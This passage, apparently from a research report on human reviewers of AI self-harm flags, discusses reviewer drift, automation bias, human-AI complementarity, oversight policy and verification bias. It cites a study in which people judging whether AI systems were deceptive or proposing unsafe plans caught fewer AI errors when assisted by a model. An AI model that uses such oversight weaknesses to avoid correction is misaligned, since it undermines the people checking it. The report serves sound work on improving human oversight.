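If reviewers do tire, whether they wrongly dismiss or wrongly escalate flags may depend on how the company designs their screen. Dismissing a flag is easier when it takes one click and escalating requires a written justification. Rest should reverse ordinary tiredness, so tiredness would count as drift only if it built up over weeks or months.

Burnout and repeated exposure to distressing material could have that kind of lasting effect, but the evidence is weak. In the earlier studies of social workers and crisis counselors, trauma symptoms were associated with lower risk scores, and longer hours with less use of active rescue. Burnout made no detectable difference. Both studies compared different people at a single point in time, so they can't show that the work changed anyone's standard. To test that, a company would have to measure new reviewers' judgments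 before they started and again after months on the job.

### Drift in psychiatric trials

The most direct measurements of drift come from clinical trials and mental health services, where staff score patients' symptoms repeatedly. In a drug trial, a clinician who gradually becomes stricter about what counts as severe depression could make a useless drug look effective. Yet only three of 63 depression trials published in two leading psychiatric journals between 1996 and 2000 reported on drift.

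*Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D* (Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2011) compared the scores 167 raters gave videotaped interviews just after training with those they gave 12 months later. The raters used the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression.

| | After training | 12 months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with one another (intraclass correlation) | 0.752 | 0.730 |
| Concordance with experts' ratings | 99.3% | 87% |

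Agreement among the raters barely changed, but their match with the experts fell by 12 points. The two measures use different scales, and only some of the raters had drifted. Still, a company that tracked only agreement between its reviewers could have missed most of this drop.

Another study, *Interrater Reliability of Using Brief Standardized Outcome Measures* (2011), tested case managers at an American community mental health center on short scales for symptoms of psychosis. Of the 36 who had passed the first test, 12 failed a later one with new interviews. Some of these failures were probably due to luck, because a person who barely passes one test can fail the next without having changed. Luck probably also explains some of the improvement after individual training, when 16 of the 29 people who had failed passed a retest.

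Only one of these studies measured drift in ratings of self-harm. Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, followed clinicians in Ontario who rated written cases about children. Over three years, the correlation between their self-harm ratings and the official answers fell from 0.994 to 0.977 for clinicians trained by a central team, and from 0.998 to 0.953 for those trained by colleagues. By the third year, only 193 of the 315 clinicians trained by the central team remained, and 32 of the 140 trained by colleagues. The changes are small, and the researchers warned that they may be spurious because the study ran many tests.

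A correlation is also a poor way to detect drift. If a clinician started scoring every child one level lower, the scores would still rise and fall with the official answers, so the correlation would stay close to 1. The Ontario clinicians could therefore have become noticeably more lenient or strict without the study showing it.

### What recalibration achieved

Training companies report large improvements when they check raters' work and correct their mistakes. *Examining the Impact of Ongoing Assessment Feedback on Site Rater Performance* (Baldwin, Avrumson and colleagues, 2015) found that errors in a schizophrenia trial fell from 4.0 per visit before raters received feedback to 1.2 afterward. But the study had no control group, and a typical rater had only one visit before the feedback and five after, so practice may explain part of the gain. The errors also included missing notes and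 skipped steps, which are easier to fix than poor judgment.

Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, used a stronger check, in which a second rater scored recordings of 3,736 interviews without seeing the first rater's scores. The two scores differed by more than 6 points on a 60-point depression scale in 6.7% of interviews. The company phoned raters who were often far off. Nearly all of them improved, and it removed three who did not. Large disagreements were less common at the end of the trials (4.2%) than at the initial screening (11.5%), the opposite of what unchecked drift would produce. Agreement was highest on the item about suicidal thoughts, one of ten on the scale.

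The trials had no unmonitored group either, and raters with unusually bad results tend to improve somewhat by chance. Even so, the results are reasonable evidence for regular checks. Experience cannot replace these checks, since *Evaluating rater competency for CNS clinical trials* found that clinical experience alone did not make raters competent, while repeated training improved their scoring.

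Review teams should be careful about copying the method, though, because most flagged conversations are false alarms, whereas most patients in a depression trial have symptoms to score. If a supervisor gave feedback on every real case, reviewers would mostly hear that they were right to dismiss the flag, and the search experiments suggest that this would make them stricter about what they count as dangerous. Feedback on a practice set with many dangerous cases might work better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and the only one that worked was giving them short bursts of searches with feedback in which targets were common, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also increased false alarms.

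### The missing evidence on imminent risk

Almost nobody has measured drift in decisions about imminent risk. Some trials that use the Columbia suicide scale guard against it. The protocol for *A randomized controlled trial to compare the effects of time-restricted eating* requires monthly checks of agreement and retraining if raters drift, and *Suicide Reduction in Schizophrenia via Exercise (SUnRISE)* requires raters to renew their certification every year. But nobody seems to have published how much raters drift on that scale.

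No study seems to have given crisis counselors or AI companies' reviewers the same imminent-risk cases again after months or years, so we don't know how quickly their standards drift, or whether they usually become stricter or looser.

### A fall from 16% to 10%

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example escalates 16% of flagged cases. The company then updates its detector, and the reviewer's escalation rate falls to 10%.

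The new detector may have added 7,000 easily dismissed false alarms, such as song lyrics, and the reviewer escalates only 1% of them. Or the queue may be unchanged, but the reviewer now wants more evidence before escalating. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones as well as before, and that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of case.

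| | Before the update | More easy false alarms, same standard | Same queue, stricter standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged cases | 10,890 | 17,890 | 10,890 |
| Dangerous cases escalated | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 | 609 of 900 |
| Harmless cases escalated | 999 of 9,990 | 1,069 of 16,990 | 479 of 9,990 |
| Escalation rate | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Escalations that are truly dangerous | 42% | 40% | 56% |

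The stricter reviewer misses 111 more of the dangerous cases. A manager who looked only at the last row would think this reviewer had improved, because a larger share of the alerts are right.

The most useful comparison uses only cases that both versions of the detector would flag, which the company can find by running the old version on the new conversations. If the reviewer still escalates about 16% of them, the mix of cases has changed. If that rate has also fallen to 10%, the reviewer's standard has probably changed. The reviewer could also judge some old cases again without knowing the earlier decisions.

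Other facts can help:

- The size of the queue. If it has barely grown, 7,000 extra false alarms can't be the explanation.
- The date of the fall. A sudden drop on the day of the update suggests a new mix, while a decline that began weeks earlier suggests drift.
- Other reviewers' rates. If only one reviewer's rate fell and everyone draws from the same queue, the mix is an unlikely cause. If all the rates fell, the team may have a new mix, a new instruction or a shared drift.
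- The written policy. If a manager told reviewers that week to escalate only explicit plans, the change was deliberate.

A lower share of dangerous cases would not explain the fall by itself. This reviewer used to escalate 10% of harmless cases, so the escalation rate would fall to 10% only if the queue contained no dangerous cases. The harmless cases must also have become easier to dismiss, or the reviewer's standard must have changed.

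Both explanations can be true, because a new mix of cases can itself cause drift. The extra false alarms would lower the share of dangerous cases from 8.3% to 5%, so the escalation rate would drop on the day of the update. It would then rise if reviewers began to see danger in vaguer messages, or fall further if they came to expect false alarms.

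## What the machine's flag does to human judgment

Human review is most useful when the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 100 conversations, and a reviewer who didn't know about the flags would misjudge 10 of them. The review removes 90 false alarms if the flags don't influence the reviewer, but none if the reviewer always trusts the detector.

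People who review flagged conversations can't be fully independent, because they know that software picked out the case. Their screen may also show a risk score, which gives them the detector's answer before they have formed their own. If the screen highlights the words that triggered the detector, reviewers might focus on those and miss a later message in which the user explains that they were quoting a song.

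In the earlier example, the detector flagged 10,890 of a million conversations, and 900 of the flagged conversations were dangerous. Suppose the flag alarms the reviewer, which raises their sensitivity from 80% to 95% but lowers their specificity from 90% to 60%.

| | Original reviewer | Reviewer influenced by the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous cases escalated | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Harmless cases escalated | 999 of 9,990 | 3,996 of 9,990 |
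| Escalations that are truly dangerous | 42% | 18% |

The influenced reviewer catches 135 more dangerous cases but sends 2,997 more false alerts, about 22 for each extra case caught. A company that would accept up to 19 false alerts to avoid one missed case, as in the earlier calculation, should find 22 slightly too many.

The reviewer has also become worse at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. Under the bell-curve assumption from the drift example, a reviewer who only required less evidence could reach 95% sensitivity with about 3,160 false alerts. The other 840 or so come from poorer judgment. Every case in the queue has a flag, so the flag can't help a reviewer tell them apart. Before reading a case, the reviewer can learn from the flag only that the chance of danger is about 8.3%.

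### How people react to flags

Automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output, can cause two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes *commission errors*, in which someone follows wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. Escalating a song lyric because the detector flagged it is a commission error, while skimming past a goodbye message because the software highlighted a different paragraph is an omission error. In a queue that contains only flagged cases, automation bias mostly pushes reviewers toward escalation.

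*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first number you see. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes a teacher who sees "AI content: 87%" before reading an essay. A reviewer who would otherwise estimate a 20% chance of danger might say 50% after seeing a score of 87, or 10% after seeing a 7. Anchoring can therefore push reviewers toward escalation or dismissal, depending on the score.

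*Alert fatigue* makes reviewers more likely to dismiss flags. People who receive too many start to evaluate each one less carefully, and overriding them can become a habit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared nurses at one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

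Clinicians override more than 90% of alerts from some medication systems, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. But an override may be the right response to an irrelevant alert, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. In the review-queue example, 92% of flags are false, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 92% of them.

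Reviewers who distrust a system after false alarms are also more likely to dismiss its flags. Unlike a tired reviewer, who may stop reading closely, a distrustful one may read every word and still give the flag no weight. Researchers call the tendency to reject a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*. According to Medical Economics, it appears in roughly 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that some hospital staff went further and deliberately disabled alarms after earlier experiences of unsustainable fatigue.

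The same reviewer could trust the detector too much at first and too little after months of false alarms, so a company can't assume that its flags make reviewers too cautious.

### When the software is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine predates today's AI models. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

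| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without any suggestion. The radiologists also had more reason to trust the software than most reviewers do, since most of its suggestions were right.

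False alarms are the more relevant test for a review queue. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When a scan had a false mark, inexperienced readers called it unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. Thirty readings in each of the three experience groups are too few to show how much experience helps, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

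Language models can also mislead doctors, even doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

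Physicians given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors in real clinics may be less easily led. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in 2026, compared specialists' notes on patients who had first used a chatbot with their notes on other patients. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the specialists had probably not just copied the chatbot's assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the specialists would have caught any.

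### Recommendations and plain flags

One experiment tested a decision similar to the one that AI companies' reviewers make. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were supposed to call the police only if the man in crisis might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

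Participants who received no AI advice showed no detectable bias. Some others received advice from a model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the advice was a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for White men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for others. Non-experts showed similar or larger gaps.

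When the same model only flagged a call for risk of violence, neither group showed a detectable bias. The study was too small to show that flags are harmless, and for clinicians judging Black men, the difference between recommendations and flags could be due to chance. But participants clearly followed the biased model less when it only raised a flag. A reviewer's screen should therefore probably show "possible self-harm" rather than "alert the parent".

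That experiment used GPT-2, which is now very old. No published study seems to have planted wrong flags from a current model in a queue of real self-harm conversations.

### Fewer corrections at the same accuracy

The clearest measurement of how recent models reduce the independence of human judgment comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about AI safety, such as whether an AI system was being deceptive or had proposed an unsafe plan. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used their most common answer.

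In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | No help | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
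| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. An organization that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this. Shi and colleagues had even hidden Sonnet's confidence and shuffled its answers to discourage people from deferring to it. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help. The researchers caution that they can't prove the help caused these differences.

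### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that professionals can resist a wrong score comes from a technical fault in a child-welfare tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's history. If the tool rated the risk of the child's removal from home at 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. The county later found that the fault had given the tool wrong data, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

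De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers' decisions followed the tool's scores more closely after it was introduced, so they had not ignored it, but they often departed from it when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

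Those extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the investigated families in that range, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were much worse at catching scores that were too high. They resisted these mainly at the top of the scale, where they investigated 57% of reports wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all reports with that mark. This is discouraging for AI companies because their reviewers see only what the detector flags, so the errors they have to catch are false flags, which are scores that are too high.

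De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. Workers could still consult the call and the original records, and the tool displayed no reasons or summary that might have discouraged them from looking at the records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer who has only worked from a detector's queue lacks that experience. The study had no random assignment, and most of the scoring errors were small.

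### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). The second comparison matters because even when AI advice improves a person's performance, the AI might do better still by itself.

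The result depended on who was better to start with. Combinations beat both when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

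Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, human review will become harder to justify as detectors improve, unless reviewers have information the detector lacks.

Newer studies mostly find small gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, by choosing between them based on how confident each was. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. When people could see the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because they adopted its correct suggestions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found a larger benefit on a stock-ordering task, where people working with a language model did about 10% better than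 the better of the two alone.

In Shi and colleagues' study, a referee who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted people would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The methods they tested for choosing between the two barely improved accuracy on average.

The results suggest a reason to use people instead of another AI model for the second check. People's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. But this advantage depends on people forming their own view, because the AI's help made their errors overlap more with the AI's.

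The most impressive success comes from another child-protection agency, where Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial with 4,681 participants, reported in *Better Together?*. For some of the families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a risk score based on past child-welfare records, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

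The teams didn't just follow the score. Their notes suggest that having it gave them more time to think about what had changed in a family, and most of the benefits came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because letting the tool decide was legally and practically infeasible.

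### Green's argument against relying on oversight

A human check can make a system more acceptable without making it safer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument from a survey of 41 policy documents, most of them passed or proposed laws. The argument has three steps:

1. People can't reliably oversee algorithms. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and give extra weight to whatever factors the algorithm emphasizes.
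2. The promise of a human check still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected.
3. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the worker who made the final decision, even though that worker had little control over the system.

Green's example of the third step is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched the wrong man. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the system. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the chief also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

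Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Green writes about governments but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. OpenAI's promise that a trained person reviews every Trusted Contact notification is the kind of assurance Green distrusts, because the company hasn't published how often those reviewers are right.

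The two child-protection studies are the strongest counterevidence because they show professionals improving on a flawed tool in real decisions. Even an imperfect reviewer can do some good. In the review-queue example, the reviewer influenced by the flag stops 5,994 of the 9,990 false alerts, but also dismisses 45 dangerous cases.

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and calls the limit "an open empirical question". The dispute is over what to assume about untested oversight, and Green's default seems right because the failures are common and the successes came from particular conditions. In both child-protection studies, the score came from past records, while workers also knew what the caller had just reported. An AI company's detector and its reviewers may read the same conversation, in which case the reviewers have less to add. They would have a better chance of adding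 something if they also saw relevant information the detector doesn't use, such as earlier conversations.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override a system's output, and to stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on that output too much.

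These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III covers areas such as hiring, education and policing. For AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

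Article 14 may never cover a chatbot's self-harm detector. The closest entry in Annex III concerns systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for emergency services or triage emergency patients. A company's internal queue for alerting parents doesn't clearly fit that description.

A company could make every reviewer aware of automation bias and still have a team that believes most flags. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system, and the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice after 20 hours of AI training.

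### What to show the reviewer

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers read the conversation and record how dangerous it seems before they see the detector's score. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision first improved people's use of an algorithm.

A trial with clinicians was less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosed cases with ordinary resources, with AI advice at the start, or with AI advice after they had reached their own view. Compared with ordinary resources, scores were 9.9 points higher when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when the clinicians did, a difference that could be due to chance. But seeing good advice early does little harm, so this result may not hold for a queue in which most flags are false.

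Even if having reviewers judge a case before they see the score doesn't improve final decisions, it leaves a record of their first judgment, so a company can check whether the changes they make after seeing the score tend to be improvements. Their first judgment still isn't fully independent, because they know every case in the queue has been flagged.

Showing reviewers the detector's reasons is a more popular idea with weaker support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people made more mistakes when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none, whether the suggestion came as a label, a written reason or highlighted text. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

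Highlighting could still help reviewers find a single suicidal remark in a long conversation. A sensible compromise would be to have reviewers read and rate the conversation first, then show them the highlighted passages and ask whether they missed anything. For very long conversations, reviewers may need the highlights from the start and should be told to read the messages before and after each one.

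Mixing unflagged conversations into the queue, without marking which are which, is the only one of these remedies that hides the flag itself. Reviewers could then no longer assume that the detector had found something in every case. Reviewing unflagged conversations would also show whether the detector misses dangerous ones, which a company can't learn if it checks only flagged ones.

But mixing in unflagged conversations takes a lot of reviewer time. If the company in the example added one random unflagged conversation for every flagged one, its reviewers would need another 900 hours and expect to find about one more dangerous case. The share of dangerous cases in the queue would fall from 8.3% to 4.1%, which might cause the drift that experiments with rare targets have found. Adding one unflagged case for every ten flags would take only about 90 hours, but reviewers could still safely assume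 that nearly every case had a flag.

Reviewers would also easily recognize random conversations, since most would be about homework or recipes. Conversations that the detector scored just below its cut-off would be better, because they look like flagged cases and are more likely to include risks it missed. Either way, employees would read private conversations that no system had flagged, so a company would need to tell its users and keep the number small.

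## Whether reviewers' decisions can serve as ground truth

To train a detector or measure how well it works, a company needs example conversations with known answers, which researchers call *ground truth*. Reviewers already decide which flagged conversations are dangerous, so the company could use their decisions as the answers.

According to Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018), the company trained a detector for suicidal posts on posts that friends and family had reported, using its reviewers' decisions as the labels. Posts that reviewers had dismissed were especially useful, according to Card's *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018), because many were exaggerated complaints about things like homework, which earlier versions of the detector had confused with real distress. Facebook has since added a note to both articles that they may be outdated. OpenAI's descriptions of its alerts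 leave open whether it also uses reviewers' decisions as training labels.

The argument for this practice goes roughly like this:

1. Qualified reviewers mostly agree about which cases need action.
2. When they agree, they are right.
3. They would make the same decisions if no software had flagged the cases.
4. The company can safely ignore conversations that the software didn't flag.
5. So reviewers' decisions can train the detector and measure its accuracy.

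The third premise is already doubtful, because people correct fewer of an AI's mistakes once they have seen its answer. The other premises need a closer look.

### Whether qualified reviewers agree

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a study of VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Language models played ten users with different levels of risk and talked to three chatbots, which produced 90 simulated conversations. Six clinicians, two psychologists and four counselors or family therapists, trained on a detailed scoring guide. Three of the six then independently rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk and whether it guided the user to human help. They rated each aspect as best practice, suboptimal,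 high potential for harm or not relevant.

All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of the 450 judgments. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Because these figures are cumulative, agreement on the later conversations alone was probably closer to 0.75. The decline could be slight drift, but each batch of 30 came from a different chatbot, and some chatbots' answers were harder to rate. It is unclear how far agreement would have fallen without the feedback.

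The clinicians' most common disagreement, 63 of 229, was between the opposite ratings "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because the scoring guide makes one harmful item decide the rating for a whole aspect. The clinicians also disagreed more often about the aspect closest to an escalation decision, whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care (34% of conversations), than about the five aspects overall (25%).

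Four language models then rated the same conversations with the same guide. Their alphas against the clinicians' consensus ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, so they agreed with the consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But the models caught only 77% to 85% of the failures that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and rules may have raised the clinicians' agreement. This matters a lot if the labels are supposed to represent clinical opinion in general, and less if a company only wants its own staff to be consistent.

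Clinicians from more varied backgrounds have agreed less. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, had ten clinicians rate 30 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots, three to each conversation. Alpha was 0.55, even with two calibration sessions. The clinicians struggled to agree on when a chatbot should ask about risk and when asking might introduce a new worry. They concluded that the ground truth of clinical safety can be "quite subjective".

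An AI judge matched the majority of these clinicians on 91% of judgments, but that figure overstates their agreement. Most of the judgments were only about whether a safety rule applied to the conversation, and the figure excludes 46 judgments on which the three clinicians gave three different answers. On the 58 judgments where the majority and the AI both rated the chatbot's response itself, alpha was 0.66.

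OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that expert clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI did not correct these figures for chance. If half of the responses were undesirable, they would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and alpha across all the ratings was 0.15. The psychiatrists had some of their largest disagreements over responses about suicide and self-harm.

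These figures overstate how far apart the psychiatrists were. The average deviation was only about half a point, and the intraclass correlations may be low partly because the responses were similar in quality. But some of the disagreement was clearly about principles. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for "boundaries" because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. More practice with the scale wouldn't necessarily reduce this disagreement, because both psychiatrists understood the scale but wanted different things from a chatbot.

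The difference in scoring methods probably explains much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.15. VERA-MH's guide breaks each aspect into specific items, such as whether the chatbot named a crisis service that is open all day, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy.

These experts all judged chatbots' responses, which is easier in some ways than deciding whether a user is in danger. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists did something closer to the reviewer's task when they rated the severity of 94 user messages. They chose the same level for 59 of them (kappa = 0.51). Qualified reviewers therefore agree well enough on specific, observable facts, but it is doubtful that they agree on the overall judgment that a company would use as its label.

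### Whether agreement makes them right

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study also rated how much danger each simulated user was in. The researchers could check these ratings because they had told the language model what level of risk to portray. The ratings matched the intended level in 149 of 208 cases and were too low in 53 of the other 59.

The clinicians may not have been at fault, since the model could have played a high-risk user too mildly. But the researchers also designed some users to reveal little, as many real people do. Several reviewers can all read such a conversation correctly and still give it the wrong label.

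Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) designed a method for training a model on experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. They warn that experts can also be consistent because they share false beliefs or biases, and that past decisions alone can't show whether this is the reason. Clinicians also predict self-harm poorly, so their agreement is weak evidence about what will happen.

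### The conversations nobody checks

A company that reviews only flagged conversations will overestimate the share of risky conversations its detector catches. This is *verification bias*, the distortion that results when only some cases, usually those with a positive test, get a full check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors verify only positive results, the test's sensitivity will look too high and its specificity too low.

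*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

If doctors count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But 5 of the 40 patients who had a biopsy after a normal scan had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. By the same reasoning, the 100 patients with abnormal scans have about 67 cancers. The scan's sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

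This correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes to Begg and Greenes, assumes that unchecked patients resemble checked patients with the same result. Someone must also check at least a few negative results, and the correction works badly when they find very few misses.

A detector of dangerous conversations has that problem. In the million-conversation example, 100 of the 989,110 conversations that the detector does not flag are dangerous. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these 989,110 at random and judge them perfectly. On average they would find about one dangerous conversation, but they have a 36% chance of finding none. The company would estimate the detector's sensitivity at 100% if they found none, 90% if they found one, and 82% if they found two.

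Reading conversations that a second detector has flagged is more efficient than reading random ones. Slingshot AI did this with 20,000 real conversations with Ash, its mental health chatbot (*Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). A language model searched the conversations for suicide or self-harm risk, and two psychologists read the ones it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had not flagged. A third psychologist settled disagreements.

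MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that the language model flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already caught. The clinicians found that 80 of the other 344 were high-risk. If all 456 were also high-risk, the classifier had missed at least 80 of 536, or 15%. Reviewers who saw only the classifier's flags would have found none of these 80.

Ash itself had responded appropriately in 77 of the 80 and failed in three. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom worked for Slingshot, report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three out of 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians did not confirm a high risk, and excluding those raises the rate to about 0.56%. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because a conversation that both systems missed never reached a psychologist, so the true rate could be higher still.

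Facebook had a partial solution to this problem, because friends and family reported posts that its software might have missed. Friends and family don't see a person's private conversations with a chatbot, so they can't report what the software misses there.

### What the labels would cost

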